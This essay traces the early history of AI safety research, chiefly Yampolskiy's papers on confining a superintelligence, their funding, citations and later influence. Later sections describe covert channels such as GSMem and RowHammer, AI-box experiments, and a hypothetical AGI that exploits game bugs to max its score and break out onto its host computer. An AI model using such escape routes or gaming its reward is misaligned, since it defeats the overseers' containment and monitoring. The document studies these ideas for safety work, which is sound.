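In January 2012 Oxford also advertised a three-year post on machine superintelligence, with a salary of £29,099 to £39,107. The University of Oxford's *Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship* (2012) placed the post in the Faculty of Philosophy, under a programme that Bostrom directed. Sandberg forwarded the advertisement to an Extropian mailing list, hoping that some of its readers would apply.

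The Oxford authors collaborated with the Singularity Institute more than Yampolskiy did, although it employed none of them:

- **Bostrom** wrote a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI with Yudkowsky, an article with Shulman on what evolution suggests about the difficulty of building AI, and a piece on Friendly AI with Muehlhauser.
- **Sandberg** wrote a paper with Shulman on brain emulation and AGI. It came from the list of papers for which the institute had sought donations in 2010.
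- **Armstrong** followed his abstract with Shulman with two papers on predictions of AI, both written with Sotala. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) explains that the institute's researchers had assembled the 257 predictions analysed in the first one. MIRI later added a note that an error in this dataset had affected the findings.

Armstrong presented the first of these prediction papers at the Singularity Summit and began by thanking the institute for the invitation. By 2024, MIRI listed him as a research associate, which shows that the connection lasted but isn't evidence about his ties in 2012.

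These were collaborations between two groups of similar standing. Yudkowsky had responded to Bostrom's idea of an oracle and contributed to a book that Bostrom co-edited. The institute's researchers were as much a part of Bostrom's circle as he was of theirs.

### University money and outside editors

Yampolskiy's profile lists the US National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, EA Ventures and the Future of Life Institute as funders of his work, but does not link them to particular papers. EA Ventures and the Future of Life Institute began making grants after 2013, so they cannot have paid for the papers of 2011 to 2013. The three government agencies could have, but they are at least as likely to have funded his research on biometrics and computer security. Neither the *Topoi* preprint nor the survey mentions a grant.

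The National Science Foundation paid for a four-year fellowship during Yampolskiy's doctorate, which he finished in 2008. Apart from that, the clearest public support for his work on superintelligence is his salary from the University of Louisville, a state university. Assistant professors largely choose their own topics, so the salary gave him time to work on the subject but doesn't imply that the university thought it important.

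The venues are better evidence of academic independence. Awret, who edited the symposium that included "Leakproofing the Singularity", had planned it with Chalmers. Müller, who edited the Thessaloniki volume, had connections with Oxford but none with the Singularity Institute that would explain his choice of papers. In 2012 *Topoi* also published "On How to Build a Moral Machine", by Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord, so critics of machine ethics could not expect easy acceptance there. Häggström, who invited the survey for a physics journal, was a statistician at a Swedish university.

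Some of these venues had indirect links to the institute. Chalmers wrote his article after an invitation to the Singularity Summit, and the January 2013 newsletter praises Vassar for building a relationship with him. Without that invitation, the symposium Yampolskiy wrote for might not have happened, though the institute did not choose the editors or reviewers.

| Paper | Authors | Employer | Tie to the institute | Venue |
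|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?" and "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" | Yampolskiy | University of Louisville | Visiting fellow in 2010, by his own account | Thessaloniki conference and Springer volume |
| "Leakproofing the Singularity" | Yampolskiy | University of Louisville | As above; adviser in 2012 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
| "Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI" | Armstrong | University of Oxford | Joint abstract with Shulman in 2011 | Thessaloniki conference and Springer volume |
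| "Thinking Inside the Box" | Armstrong, Sandberg, Bostrom | University of Oxford | All three wrote other work with its staff | *Minds and Machines* |
| "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" | Yampolskiy, Fox | University of Louisville; Fox was a software architect | Fox was a research associate; preprint under the institute's name | *Topoi* |
| "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" | Sotala, Yampolskiy | The institute; University of Louisville | Paid Sotala and published the first version | MIRI technical report, then *Physica Scripta* |

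### What a fellowship can prove

Yampolskiy visited the institute in 2010, so the visit could have influenced the papers he presented in 2011. But the programme attracted people who already cared about the risk from AI, many of whom had found the programme through LessWrong. His interest may have led to the fellowship, or the stay may have turned a vague interest into a research topic. To tell which, one would need something he wrote about controlling a superintelligence before he went, and the name of a biometric technique is not enough.

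Employment is stronger evidence, because an employer can choose what its staff work on. The institute could have given Sotala another project or declined to publish his report, but it had no such power over Yampolskiy or the Oxford authors. Even so, Sotala disagreed with Yudkowsky on at least one point. The survey he wrote with Yampolskiy recommended Oracle AI as a stepping stone, although Yudkowsky had denied that building an oracle would save any theoretical work.

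A lack of formal ties to the Singularity Institute does not show that an author was not influenced by it, since its main ideas were free to read online. An author could base a paper on Yudkowsky's essays without any contact with the institute, and the influence would show up in the reference list instead of the acknowledgements.

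## Whom the papers cited and who cited them

Two of the papers have reference lists short enough to sort by hand. Yampolskiy listed 75 works in "What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?", his 2011 review of other people's proposals, and Yampolskiy and Fox listed 89 in their *Topoi* article the following year. The lists show which writers Yampolskiy relied on to support particular claims, but they are imperfect evidence of influence, because authors cite works they disagree with and forget to cite works that shaped their thinking.

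### Sorting the references

The table below puts each work in one group. Papers that Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote go in his group. Any other work goes under the Singularity Institute if any of its authors ever worked or held a title there. Of the remaining works, those with an author who ever worked at the Oxford institute go under that institute. The rest are grouped by subject, and "everything else" includes philosophy, biology and science fiction.

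| Group | "Singularity Paradox" (2011) | *Topoi* article (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute authors | 12 (16%) | 14 (16%) |
| Oxford institute authors | 3 (4%) | 3 (3%) |
| Other writers on the singularity or AGI | 35 (47%) | 14 (16%) |
| Machine ethics | 4 (5%) | 26 (29%) |
| Computer security | 0 | 1 (1%) |
| Mainstream AI | 8 (11%) | 7 (8%) |
| Yampolskiy's own work | 3 (4%) | 9 (10%) |
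| Everything else | 10 (13%) | 15 (17%) |
| Total | 75 | 89 |

About one in six works in each list came from the Singularity Institute, although Yampolskiy wrote the first paper alone and the second with one of the institute's research associates. Yudkowsky alone wrote seven of the institute's 12 works in the first list and six of its 14 in the second.

Some of the sorting is doubtful. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter together, which could go to either institute. Sotala wrote the 2009 paper in the first list before his first stay at the Singularity Institute. In the second list, two of the institute's works are by Fox, one of the article's authors, so they are also self-citations. Without such cases, the institute's share falls to 13 per cent of the first list and 12 per cent of the second.

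A looser rule would also count works by Goertzel and Kurzweil, who advised the institute; one of the two works by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a talk at its 2007 Summit; and the Yudkowsky essay that Yampolskiy cites for Bostrom's Oracle AI. This would raise the institute's share to 27 per cent of the first list and 18 per cent of the second. But most of the increase in the first list comes from five works by Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy introduces as a frequent critic of Friendly AI. It would be odd to count a critic's works as evidence of the institute's influence, so the lower figures are nearer the truth.

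### Sources for the danger

The shares understate how much the two papers depend on the institute, because some references matter far more to the argument than others. At the start of the 2011 paper, Yampolskiy cites eight works by a varied group, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, for the prediction that a machine will match humans at every task within 20 to 200 years. For the claim that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, he cites only two works, one by Yudkowsky and one by Bostrom.

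Section 2 of the *Topoi* article contains most of the case that a superintelligence would be dangerous. It cites 36 works, ten of them by Singularity Institute authors. This is 28 per cent, compared with 16 per cent of the whole list. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine of about human level will soon become superhuman (Chalmers), because improving itself would help it achieve almost any aim (Omohundro).
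2. Its goals need not be humane. The support here comes from Marcus Hutter, an academic AI researcher, whose mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, AIXI, works with any goal at all.
3. It would keep whatever goals it had, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve them (Omohundro again, with the Gandhi example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky).
4. Rules would not restrain it in situations that its designers never foresaw (Yudkowsky, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky).
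5. Nor would law and trade, which work only between parties that need each other (Fox and Shulman).
6. Designers would have to give it the whole range of human values, because optimising one value and neglecting the others tends to end in disaster (Yudkowsky).

Yampolskiy and Fox could have made the second step with AIXI alone, and the third follows from ordinary reasoning about goals. The last three steps, which make machine ethics and simple constraints look inadequate, rest almost entirely on work by people at the Singularity Institute. The mathematical difficulty involving Löb's theorem also comes from the institute. Yampolskiy and Fox cite a video of a talk Yudkowsky gave at the 2011 Singularity Summit for it.

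The largest group of references in the *Topoi* article is on machine ethics, but the article takes almost none of its argument from them. Of these 26 works, 20 appear in the first two paragraphs, where Yampolskiy and Fox list the field's many names and complain that it has made no real progress. Counting references alone would make machine ethics look like the article's main source, although Yampolskiy and Fox mainly criticize the field.

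Eight works in the 2011 list come from mainstream AI. Five concern Asimov's laws or ways of keeping software agents within limits, and two are by Alan Turing. Only one, a panel report, deals with superintelligence as a current question. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body of American AI researchers, convened the panel, which met in 2008 and 2009 and recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy quoted the report among the views of people who denied that there was a problem. In 2011 he had no papers on the danger itself to cite from mainstream AI researchers, except those who had joined the singularity debate.

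### Sources for the methods

Computer security influenced Yampolskiy more than the table suggests. The only outside security paper in either list is the 2003 article by Luis von Ahn and colleagues on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Lampson is in neither list, but the definition of confinement in the *Topoi* article is Lampson's problem adapted to AI. Yampolskiy and Fox take that definition from "Leakproofing the Singularity", which counts as Yampolskiy's own work.

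Five of the nine works in that group concern security in some form. Three are about artimetrics, one is about CAPTCHAs and one is the article on confinement. So security came into the *Topoi* article through Yampolskiy's earlier research, but sorting the references by author hides this. Counting references can miss this kind of influence in general, since people seldom cite anyone for what they learned as students or use every day at work.

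In his 2011 paper, Yampolskiy named network security and encryption as related fields but cited no outside work from either. For confinement itself he cited Drexler, Vinge, Chalmers, Yudkowsky and his own forthcoming article. Earlier writers on boxing an AI were not security researchers, and Yampolskiy was one of very few people who knew both literatures.

### "A few devoted enthusiasts"

At the end of the 2011 paper, Yampolskiy wrote that "a few devoted enthusiasts" had long brought this kind of work to the public informally, through forums, blogs and personal websites. He wanted it to join mainstream science and perhaps become its own field. By a rough count, 22 of the 75 entries in his own reference list point to blogs, personal sites, Wikipedia or the institute's website. They include six of the list's seven works by Yudkowsky and many of those by Goertzel and Hibbard.

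The *Topoi* article has only about seven such entries among 89, including the video of Yudkowsky's talk and a 2005 message by Vassar to the SL4 mailing list. It cites Vassar's message and Yampolskiy's article on confinement for the warning that the tiny currents in an AI's circuits already interact with the outside world. The share fell from 29 to 8 per cent partly because the *Topoi* article cites 26 journal articles on machine ethics, but without them the figure would still be only 11 per cent.

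The change was partly in the literature itself. Yudkowsky had begun to publish in conference proceedings, Chalmers's article had appeared in a journal, and people at both institutes had chapters and articles in press. Yampolskiy and Fox cite several of these as "forthcoming", including the Oxford paper on Oracle AI. They were also writing for philosophers, who would take a journal article more seriously than a blog post. But the *Topoi* article still cites six works by Yudkowsky, only two of which had an academic publisher.

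Yampolskiy and Fox ended their paper by asking readers to found peer-reviewed journals and conferences on the ethics of future AGI. They published it in a philosophy journal, probably because no such venues existed.

### The survey's references

Sorting the survey's citations in the same way would be less informative, because Sotala and Yampolskiy set out to cover every major proposal, including those they rejected. A long list of works by Goertzel or Hanson mainly shows that they had made many proposals. Still, the 2015 correction replaced 33 entries, all by Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard or Yudkowsky, so the survey's reference list has at least that many entries by these four, its most prominent names. They had also written or co-written 19 of the 75 works cited in the 2011 paper.

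Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey drew on much the same core of four writers, of whom only Yudkowsky was on the institute's staff. The other three often disagreed with him. But his claim that human values are fragile shaped how Sotala and Yampolskiy judged the others' proposals, an influence that can't be measured by counting references.

### The Future of Life Institute's agenda

The first large research agenda to cite these papers was the Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, from around the beginning of 2015. It covers unemployment, law and autonomous weapons as well as superintelligence. Its section on long-term security proposes "containers" for AI systems whose behaviour nobody has yet shown to be safe, and cites Yampolskiy's "Leakproofing the Singularity" for the idea. The reference list also includes Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey.

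The agenda goes well beyond Yampolskiy's protocol by dividing containment into several research projects. Researchers would compare virtual machines and other software barriers and attack them to find flaws. They would study how to stop an AI from sending signals through covert channels of the kind Lampson described, such as radio waves, vibrations or tiny changes in its power supply. The agenda also suggests a variant of homomorphic encryption, in this case to keep the AI from predicting or exploiting the physical effects of running its code.

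Another project would repeat Yudkowsky's box experiment and, unlike him, document the strategies and counterstrategies. Operators could also learn from the precautions around nuclear weapons, such as psychological screening, false alarms staged to see how people decide under pressure, and a rule, absent from Yudkowsky's trials, that no one person can authorise a critical step.

The agenda's most useful addition, which the 2012 papers hardly mentioned, is the requirement that AI developers should want to use the containers. The containers must therefore run at a reasonable speed, work on different hardware and provide familiar tools. According to the agenda, a container might even win users by making an AI easier to inspect. This partly addresses the problem that competition pushes people to drop safety rules, because developers have less reason to remove a container that causes them little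 trouble.

The earlier papers make up a small part of the agenda's references. Of 137 entries, three are by Yampolskiy, the third being a 2014 paper on the range of possible minds. About 20 are by MIRI's staff or from its website, one of them listed twice. Neither the *Topoi* article nor the Oxford paper on Oracle AI appears, though several other works from the Oxford institute do. The agenda thanks Bostrom for his "excellent and seminal" *Superintelligence*, and its section on containers cites the book for the idea of designing an AI and its container together. It also thanks Yudkowsky, Vassar, Muehlhauser and Sandberg, but not Yampolskiy.

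Timing may partly explain this. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, reached far more readers than any of the journal articles, and discussed boxes, oracles and goals in one place. Someone writing an agenda a few months later had little reason to look up the Oxford paper, whose main ideas Bostrom had helped to develop. Yampolskiy's definition of the confinement problem was easier to cite separately because it named and precisely stated a problem in computer security.

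### A lighter kind of container

The Future of Life Institute thanked James Babcock and János Kramár, among others, for contributing research directions. The next year they and Yampolskiy wrote *The AGI Containment Problem*, the most direct continuation of his 2012 article. They cite that article, Yudkowsky's box experiments and work by Paul Christiano as the existing literature, and say that the measures proposed so far, including Yampolskiy's own protocol, seem too burdensome for competitive AGI projects to adopt.

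In their example of the danger, researchers train an AGI to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. It explores the game thoroughly and treats bugs as just another part of its world. Human players have already found bugs that let them run any code they like inside the game, so the AGI could set its score to the largest number that fits in the game's memory, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. If the program around the game stores scores in a larger format, the AGI can do better by breaking out of the game and running code on the computer itself. It might then discover the internet and many other Mario games with low scores. Yampolskiy had assumed in his protocol that the AI might want to deceive people, but this AGI is not hostile and is only trying to raise its score.

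Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wanted a container to do more than prevent escape. It should also protect the records of what the AI did, so that the AI cannot mislead researchers about its computation. It should halt the program when a hidden check fails, let researchers repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware afterwards and keep separate experiments from communicating. These requirements come from the needs of people testing software, whereas Lampson's customer only wanted to keep his data private and the guards in Yampolskiy's 2012 paper only wanted an answer from the AI.

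They graded containers by how much trouble they cause. Light containment is no more trouble than using a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits what the AI can do. Their example of a heavy measure is Yampolskiy's rule that the AI may only answer a few multiple-choice questions. They thought heavy measures were worth studying as a "gold standard", but believed that researchers in 2016 needed only light containment and would probably accept nothing heavier. They expected an AGI that could improve itself to need more than that.

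No existing tool met all their requirements, so they proposed several imperfect layers, with alarms to catch an AI that got through one of them. Disconnecting the computer from the internet, for example, does not protect the records. Even a program written in a safe language can cause hardware errors. In the RowHammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in the row next to them.

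Babcock also presented the work at a MIRI event, and his slides, again titled *The AGI Containment Problem*, are on MIRI's website. In them he lists the multiple-choice protocol among "some expensive strategies". One of his examples is GSMem, a technique that reads and writes a computer's memory in a pattern that produces radio signals a reprogrammed mobile phone can pick up. Lampson's dishonest service of 1973 sent signals in much the same way, by varying its load on a shared computer.

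The 2016 paper also treats Yudkowsky's experiments more favourably than Yampolskiy had in 2012, when he called their protocol unscientific. He and his co-authors reported that others had replicated the result, and concluded that at some level of intelligence an untrusted AGI should no longer be allowed to talk with people. This conclusion is more cautious than the one he had drawn in Thessaloniki, and the trials can support it. The event and the use of Yudkowsky's experiments show that containment research and MIRI's circle had grown closer by 2016.

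In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt still named Yampolskiy's 2012 article as the earlier work that extended Lampson's confinement problem to AI.

### How other writers tell the field's history

Later accounts of AI safety place its beginnings differently, and the 2010–2014 papers look more or less important depending on what each account includes.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications and found a significant increase in research since 2015. Such counts don't depend on what participants remember or whom they admire. The papers on confinement and safety engineering came before this increase, but that doesn't show that they caused it. *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's agenda appeared at about the same time as the increase, and progress in machine learning was making the subject more urgent. Juric and colleagues also identify value alignment, the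 problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, as the most important long-term topic. Sotala and Yampolskiy had similarly judged value learning the most reliable approach in the long run.

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), covers only peer-reviewed research. They argue that the field is much broader than worries about extinction and largely continues older work on making technology safe. Their best reason for including only peer-reviewed work is that peer review sets a standard of quality, without which the people who write the most online could easily dominate a review of AI safety. They acknowledge that this leaves out preprints and forums such as LessWrong, which are central to some communities.

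A historian who looked only at peer-reviewed work would find Yampolskiy's papers in a conference volume and several journals, and could think he originated ideas that he openly credits to blogs and web documents. The 22 web references in his 2011 paper would be missing from the record. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's view fits part of what he did, because he wanted to connect superintelligence with ordinary work on security and software agents. He drew much more on security research than on the safety engineering named in his article's title.

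*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, starts with the field's communities and their "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. It traces the field to the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and describes how they spread through online communities, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. The survey supports this account, since it went to LessWrong readers for comment before it went to a journal.

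Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good, fits less well. It got its name only around the end of 2011, after Yampolskiy presented his Thessaloniki papers, and neither paper cites anything about it. Yampolskiy and Fox do cite Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks, including human extinction, but for its warning against learning from fiction. Ahmed and colleagues' account therefore better explains how the field grew than where these papers came from.

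Their article belongs to a special issue of the online journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argue that a small group of industrialists appears to use its power, wealth and ideology to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. This is a serious charge against a field whose main employers now include the companies it studies. It applies less to the early papers, whose authors depended on a state university, a small nonprofit and a philosophy institute. They faced a different difficulty, since mainstream AI publications had only slowly begun to cover the subject.

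In the same issue, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher argument, that the effort to build AGI, including the effort to build it safely, descends from overlapping movements such as transhumanism, Extropianism and cosmism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. The 2011 reference list partly supports the link to these movements. Nearly half of its entries are by other writers on the singularity, including Kurzweil, Drexler and de Garis. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis used the word "cosmists" for people who want to build godlike machines. The Extropians' mailing list had hosted much of the early debate.

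Citing someone does not mean agreeing with them, though. Yampolskiy discussed de Garis's suggestion that superior machines deserve to replace humanity, and answered that it was neither a solution nor an outcome most people would want. Neither list includes any work on eugenics. The evidence supports Gebru and Torres better on where the conversation took place than on what each participant believed.

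*Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, traces another line of concern about AI to mainstream science, starting with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener, a respected scientist, warned in 1960, before either institute existed, that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer. Yampolskiy did not cite him in either paper. For early warnings he cited the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines taking over, and Good, who raised the idea after Wiener.

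Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk from AI escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths. The claim that they escaped its baggage is easy to believe for 2011, when a panel of leading AI researchers had just recorded its scepticism and a young academic could expect little reward for writing about superintelligence. People could develop the subject on a blog for years without having to convince a sceptical referee.

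Yudkowsky's box experiments had been online for nine years when Yampolskiy brought them to an academic conference. In that time, nobody seems to have connected them in print with the research on covert channels that began in 1973.
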